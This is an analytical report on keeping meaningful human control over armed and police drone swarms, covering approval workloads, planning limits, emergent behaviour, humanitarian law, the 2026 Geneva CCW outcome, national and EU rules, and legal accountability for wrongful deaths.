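Some researchers, including Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, think it is unworkable for a person to approve each use of force by a decentralised swarm. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* describes a wider debate in which critics treat robot swarms as autonomous weapons that would undermine meaningful human control. In a summary cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the chair of a 2016 United Nations meeting called it "unclear" how people could keep such control over swarms of autonomous weapons.

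Part of the difficulty is that one person giving orders in sequence can't choose a route, prevent a collision, assign a task and restore a radio link for every aircraft before the situation changes (*GURU*, 2026). The paper proposes letting the aircraft handle those jobs while people set the mission's purpose and limits, deal with exceptions and give authorisation. This would give people more time for decisions about force.

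Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reach a similar conclusion. They accept that human control may be absent in some circumstances, but say this is "not an inevitable consequence of swarming technology". The time budget supports their view, because an army can choose how many requests its reviewer receives. One reviewer can't manage the workload if 30 drones request attacks at once, but the army could allow only three requests a minute instead.

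That restriction reduces a swarm's military usefulness. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that swarms may be designed to succeed through saturation, by attacking in such numbers that defences can't cope, rather than through precision. Limiting them to three attacks a minute could prevent saturation. But if the target is one air-defence site, a person can approve the site once and let 30 drones attack it together. Individual approval becomes impractical when the drones find many different targets that are valid only briefly. Mistakes are also hardest to prevent on these missions, especially if civilians are nearby.

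### Control through planning

Others think the final approval gets too much attention. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human control as a series of decisions by developers, commanders and operators. A commander's limits on area, target type and time can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Operators may be tired, overloaded or too trusting, and in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* likewise argues that people don't need to direct every drone's movements, but must control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and any morally significant classification.

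Deptula argues in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* that responsible design and suitable control measures will let autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war and even make the use of force more ethical, and that attempts to ban them are counterproductive. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites a more limited argument by the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who finds no rule of humanitarian law that necessarily forbids some reliance on machines.

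Existing practice partly supports this position. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, so its control depends on what it knew before firing. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that fighter crews already search a defined "box" for targets that other aircraft will attack. There, though, people do the searching and identify what they find.

When a swarm searches for its own targets, the situation has much more time to change. Suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre of a district every ten minutes on average. If a missile takes one minute to reach its target and endangers anyone within 100 metres, a vehicle will enter that circle during about one flight in 300. A swarm that searches four square kilometres for half an hour will encounter 12 new vehicles on average. Halving both the area and the time would reduce this to three. Tighter limits therefore help a lot, but the commander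 still can't check those three vehicles before the mission.

Verbruggen argues that people should judge swarms as platforms instead of munitions. Far more can happen after a swarm's launch than after a munition's, so she thinks people need some control during the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini also regard the last human interaction before a weapon uses force as the most important part of the problem.

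Swarms also make it difficult to assign responsibility. GIGA, a German research institute, warns that spreading it across commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers creates an "accountability void", because nobody understands or controls enough of the system to be legally responsible. Supporters of control through planning could reply that armies already divide up work without making responsibility disappear. Just Security says states must specify who makes each judgement, where and when. If an army names who approved the area, the target types and the software's use there, investigators will at least know whom to question, but naming these people would not give them knowledge they lacked at the time.

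Planning can most convincingly replace individual approval when the area has no civilians, the mission is short and the targets are easy to recognise. In a town, planning is better used to reduce the number of approvals than to replace them all.

### The argument from speed

A bleaker view is that armies will remove people from these decisions whatever they promise, because the slower side will lose. If two swarms meet and one waits 20 seconds for a person's approval, the other may destroy it first. Each side would have a reason to remove its reviewers, even if both would prefer that everyone kept them.

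Military policy already favours speed. Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. Neither goal requires removing people, and a Pentagon directive still requires weapons to allow appropriate human judgement. But Mysyshyn told Congress that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, which leaves people less time to question a recommendation.

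A human review slows an attack only if the weapon has to wait for it. A drone flying at 15 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover three kilometres, so someone could check the target for 20 seconds during the flight without delaying the attack. Shortening a decision from two hours to five minutes would also leave enough time for that check. Removing the reviewer would not speed up finding the target or moving a weapon within range, either of which may be the slowest part of an attack.

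The argument is much stronger for defence against incoming missiles or drones, because the defenders may have only seconds to respond and the targets usually have nobody aboard. A commander can authorise automatic interception in advance, within narrow limits. The Patriot shootings showed that even this exception needs reliable identification.

The value of speed also depends on the type of attack. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that speed may be among the most important qualities in a mass attack on air defences, but that predictability may matter more against soft targets, which have little protection. A quick attack on the wrong vehicle uses up a drone without any benefit.

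Jamming may be a better argument than speed for removing people from decisions to use force. Even if a person can approve an attack in one second, the approval is useless if jamming stops it from reaching the drone, while a swarm that doesn't need approval can continue. Armies that want to keep people involved therefore need links that work under jamming, and have to accept that drones will abandon some attacks when those links fail.

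### Does emergent behaviour defeat control?

Verbruggen explains that engineers can test whether each drone meets its specification, but can't establish from the drones' programming how the whole group will behave. Designers sometimes add randomness so that the drones don't all do the same thing at once. If nobody can predict how a swarm will behave, setting limits or approving its attacks may seem pointless. However, Verbruggen adds that verifying a swarm is "not fundamentally impossible" and that researchers may solve the problem.

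To control a swarm's use of force, a commander needs to know the limits on what the swarm can do, but doesn't need to predict everything it will do. For example, the commander needs to know whether any drone can attack the village beside a field they are searching, but may not need to know which drone will search the field first.

Some of those bounds follow directly from rules for individual drones. If no drone can release a weapon outside a marked area, the swarm can't either, whatever behaviour emerges as its members move and react to each other. A proof that one drone always obeys the rule would cover every drone with the same software and equipment, provided each one knows its own position.

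A limit on the total number of attacks is harder to enforce. Suppose a commander allows ten drones to make three attacks in total, and each drone stops attacking once it has counted three across the swarm. If the network splits into two groups, each group can make three attacks, for a total of six. If every drone loses contact with the others, the ten could make 30 attacks without any drone breaking its rule.

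Before launch, the designer could instead give three of the drones permission to attack once each. The swarm could then never make more than three attacks, even if every link failed. But if one of those drones crashed, the swarm would lose a permitted attack unless the drones could safely transfer permission without copying it.

Other limits depend on how attacks combine. Three drones could each attack a military vehicle on a different side of a house. Each attack might be acceptable alone, but together they could bring the house down. Checking the drones separately would not reveal this, so the designer would need a rule for the group, such as allowing only one attack in each block until a person has looked at the damage.

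Some of the experts Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted think humans are well suited to recognising and changing a swarm's patterns, while others trust design and modelling more. Recognising a pattern may help an operator redirect a search, but it is a poor safeguard if an attack happens before the pattern becomes clear. The swarm should need approval for each attack, or carry no weapons, unless it has limits that designers can verify.

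## What do law and policy require?

Some of these limits are already legal duties. No treaty deals specifically with drone swarms, but the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to a swarm's attacks as it does to artillery. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined that protocol, but the core rules still apply to them as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding.

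The rule of *distinction* allows attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality, described earlier, rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Attackers must also take *precautions*, which include verifying targets, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warning civilians where circumstances permit. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. It doesn't define doubt as a percentage, but a swarm that attacked everyone its software rated 51% likely to be a fighter would plainly break this rule.

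### What counts as one attack?

The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", and sets no limit on their size or duration. Suppose a commander sends 30 drones into a district, and over half an hour they bomb ten targets. Nine are missile launchers in open ground. The tenth is a worn-out army truck beside an occupied house. If the whole raid counts as one attack, the advantage of destroying the launchers might outweigh the deaths in the house, but if each bombing is a separate attack, the one on the truck is probably unlawful.

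Some states have made declarations that allow the first reading. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole, and several other NATO members made similar statements. That reading makes sense when the parts of an attack depend on each other, such as when a feint draws defenders away. It is a weak justification for bombing the truck, because sparing the truck would not have saved a single launcher. The protocol also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target.

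Counting every strike separately can also hide harm, as in the earlier example of three attacks that together bring down a house. A careful commander would therefore assess both each strike and their combined effect.

### When is the judgement made, and who can cancel?

Proportionality depends on what the attackers could reasonably expect from the information they had, not on how many people died. Even after launch, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

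With a swarm, it matters to whom the danger to civilians becomes apparent. If a drone's camera records a school bus pulling up but the software doesn't send the picture to anyone, a commander could argue that no person ever learned of it. Accepting that argument would reward armies for keeping themselves ignorant. The best answer is the duty to take feasible precautions, because a commander who could have had a working video link would need a good reason for doing without one.

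Sari (2026), a legal scholar, divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. An operator who selects a specific tank can complete all four parts before launch. If the order is to attack any tank in a valley, the operator can decide beforehand that enemy tanks are lawful targets and that the software recognises them well enough, but nobody can yet establish that the particular object the system will attack is an enemy tank. Sari concludes that the duty continues until the system has selected an actual target.

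Military manuals support this reading. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, notes that the American manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target, and that Norway's requires a planned attack to locate "the right person". Whether software may make that confirmation remains disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) holds that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful. An army could reply that a well-tested sensor is sometimes the best means of verification it has. This argument is fairly strong when the target is a warship at sea, but weak when it is a pickup truck in a town.

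The protocol's duty to cancel an attack isn't limited to senior officers, so it also applies to an operator who notices a school bus. Armies therefore need to give whoever watches the video both the authority and the means to stop an attack. If operators can transmit only once a minute, as is reportedly the case for Swarmer's users, a commander has to account for that delay before launch.

### Reviewing a swarm before use

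States that have joined the protocol must also check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. It isn't obvious what lawyers should review in a swarm, because a single drone may be lawful while the group's behaviour is not, and the group keeps changing. Ten drones that can each carry one of three payloads can form 66 different mixes, and software updates add further variation.

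Nobody will test 66 swarms one by one, so a review could approve a range, such as at most four armed drones with a named version of the recognition software. The approval would lapse if somebody went outside that range. Software that keeps learning after launch would be much harder to approve. The ICRC warns that if users can't understand or predict such a weapon, it may be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it illegal everywhere.

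### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers. Decisions require consensus, so any one party can block them. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a document with no legal force. The experts adopted a list of elements on 4 September 2026.

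That left the Seventh Review Conference, in November, to decide what to do with the list. A UN General Assembly committee had voted by 163 to 5 on 29 October to urge the parties to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. These figures come from a Japanese outlet, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which also compared the main proposals with the result:

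| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

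Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority made concessions. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By about 2am on the last night, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30am both phrases were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The session ended just before 5am on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting.

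The final document that the UN posted as adopted confirms this outcome. According to the Japanese account, the experts will draft an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet in March and August 2027 and report in 2028. This goes slightly beyond their previous task, since they will now write the instrument itself instead of a list of elements. Any one party can still stop them from recommending a protocol.

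### Who wanted what

Russia had set out its position at a preparatory meeting in September. The Russian delegate argues in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-generated transcript, that humanitarian law already fully covers these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons but wants each state to decide how.

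The United States argued in a November working paper that states could put a non-binding document into effect without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changed. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

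On the other side, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and to restrict the rest. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Her group campaigns for new treaties and publishes Løvold's newsletter. Switzerland, which chaired the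 conference, called the result a significant step forward.

The American point about revision is a good one for technical guidance on testing or displays, which will go out of date. It is less convincing for a basic rule, such as a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, because better technology wouldn't make that rule obsolete.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. No single government could then veto it, but it would bind only those that joined, and the countries building the largest swarms would probably stay out. Members could also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty without the major powers might still influence which weapons their allies buy and which ones companies can export, but it would not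 directly restrain Russian or American swarms.

### What the experts' text would mean for a swarm

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, does not mention swarms. It covers them all the same, because it describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A camera drone that finds the target and a second drone that bombs it could together be one such weapon. If states adopted the draft's measures, an armed swarm would face these limits:

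| Measure in the draft | Consequence for an armed swarm |
|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The limit on attacks has to hold for the whole swarm, even if its network splits |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | The drones can replan their routes, but can't switch from trucks to buildings |
| Timely deactivation, or a way to destroy or neutralise itself | A stop order has to reach every drone, or each drone needs something like a timer |
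| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | The software can't pick out individual soldiers to attack |
| Legal review of significant modifications | A new recognition model needs a fresh check |

Most of these measures are worded as what states "should" do, which is weaker than "must". The third also gives states a choice, so a swarm that nobody could recall might still comply if its drones destroyed themselves after an hour.

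The experts changed the text before adopting it in September. According to 日本時事新聞, the final version still limits the scale, target types, duration and area of an operation, but provides for a means of deactivation only where feasible. The ICRC says that the final version omits a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

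The most important part of the September text for swarms may be its exception for weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target, or group of targets, and the timing. In a United Nations transcript of the session on 4 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains that a "specific group" means one that those people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system chooses doesn't qualify.

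Six drones that an operator sends at six marked trucks in a column are therefore outside the definition, but they would be inside it if the operator sent them to attack any truck in the area. Auterion's five quadcopters, which hit five points that a person had picked on one tank, would be outside. Swarmer's drones would be inside if operators give the command to engage before the drones have found a position, as one account suggests, but outside if operators mark each target on video first. In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, so a maker could not escape it by selling the software as a planning aid.

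Turkey reads the text differently. It put on record that the text's references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

### National and regional rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the version that took effect on 25 January 2023 as the first major update since 2012. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

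A swarm sent to find and attack vehicles on its own would need both reviews. Interceptors that defend a base against drones under an operator's supervision could be exempt, as could a swarm that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. Oliverio's coverage of a congressional hearing in September 2026 said the requirement for human judgement was still in place. *GURU* notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also requires AI used for national security to be steerable, controllable and rigorously tested.

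Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain has long argued that existing law is sufficient, and it did not join the 50 states in October. NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility and the ability to switch a system off when it misbehaves. Allies have agreed to follow these principles, but they are not legally enforceable, and each country decides how to apply them to a particular swarm.

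In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five traits of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, as distinct from acceptable ones: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, almost any swarm that operators can stop is acceptable, so China could support a ban in principle while building large armed swarms.

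The European Union has no common rule on its members' weapons, but it restricts what it funds. The European Defence Fund can't pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. Under this wording, a swarm that attacks only unoccupied vehicles could still get funding, and human control must be possible but doesn't have to be used every time. Member states can also pay for excluded projects themselves. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill these gaps, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

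### Police, border and site-security swarms

That exemption ends when a swarm passes to another user, for example when an army lends its surveillance drones to the border police. The Act then applies to the police's use, unless the government can show that this use is also purely for national security. Governments may be tempted to interpret national security broadly.

The Act treats AI that detects, recognises or identifies people for border control as high-risk, except when it checks travel documents. A border-control system that labels someone only as human, as ROBORDER said its system would, would still be high-risk because it detects people. High-risk systems need risk management, records and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so buyers should check which date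 applies.

Stricter rules apply to a police swarm that matches faces in the street as people walk past. The Act bans this except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a serious crime, and police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. Two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt police and border guards. Where it applies, this requirement would constrain a swarm designed for one operator.

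Aviation rules limit the number of aircraft more directly. In the United States, a person needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly more than one small drone at a time under the ordinary rules. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, which would let approved organisations supervise several highly automated aircraft. Police can also fly under an authorisation for government aircraft. In the EU, a company that wants to guard a warehouse with a swarm normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. EU aviation law does not cover police, customs and border-control flights unless a country chooses to include them, so the company may face stricter EU-wide rules than the police.

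Privacy law applies even if every flight is legal. In the EU, a company that watches a public area on a large scale has to assess the effect on people's privacy beforehand, have a lawful reason for collecting the pictures, and tell people that it is collecting them. Police follow a separate directive, which forbids software from making decisions on its own that have serious consequences for someone, unless a law allows it and provides safeguards. An alert that sends an officer to look is much easier to justify under this rule than one that automatically adds a name to a watch list.

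The United States has no general federal privacy law, but its constitution limits police searches. Courts have long let police look down from aircraft without a warrant. In 2021, however, a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, whose contractor had photographed about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Although people appeared only as dots, the court held that the police could reconstruct individuals' movements over several days, and that doing so without a warrant was unconstitutional. The ruling binds only part of the country, but it poses a legal risk for a police swarm designed to watch a city continuously, because continuous coverage made the Baltimore programme illegal.

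### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Suppose an armed swarm kills a family after mistaking their white pickup for a military one, and the operator had approved the target from a blurred picture. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also convicted people for recklessness. The operator could face a military charge for neglecting a duty if they approved requests without looking, but probably did nothing criminal if they had three seconds and a misleading display.

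The *commander* is responsible for crimes by subordinates that he knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. Software can't commit a crime, so if the operator didn't commit one either, this rule doesn't apply. The commander could still be criminally responsible for his own decision, for example if he sent the swarm into a busy town knowing that it confused civilian pickups with military ones. Heyns's 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* raised the possibility that nobody could devise an adequate system of legal accountability for such weapons.

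The accountability gap is real, but it also arises without autonomy. After the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, American investigators concluded that the crew had not known what they were hitting. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted nobody. GIGA warns that a swarm could widen the gap by spreading responsibility more thinly.

The *state* is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to prove which officer or programmer was at fault. But the family usually can't bring the claim, because international law leaves that to their government, and foreign courts often grant states immunity. In 1996, after Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice over the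 USS Vincennes's 1988 shooting down of the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

The maker is often well protected from liability in war. American courts generally reject design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company that hid test results in which its software misidentified pickups would therefore have a much weaker defence than one that reported them. For learned software, "reasonably precise specifications" may be hard to show, since nobody specifies how a network tells one truck from another.

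Under the experts' December draft, states would keep people responsible throughout a weapon's life and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. States can investigate an incident only if the swarm recorded who approved the target, what that person saw, and which software version proposed the target.

If a police camera drone fell on someone, the family would be in a better position, because they could sue for negligence without having to show that anyone committed a crime. A new EU directive on defective products, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, also makes manufacturers liable for faulty software without proof that they were careless.
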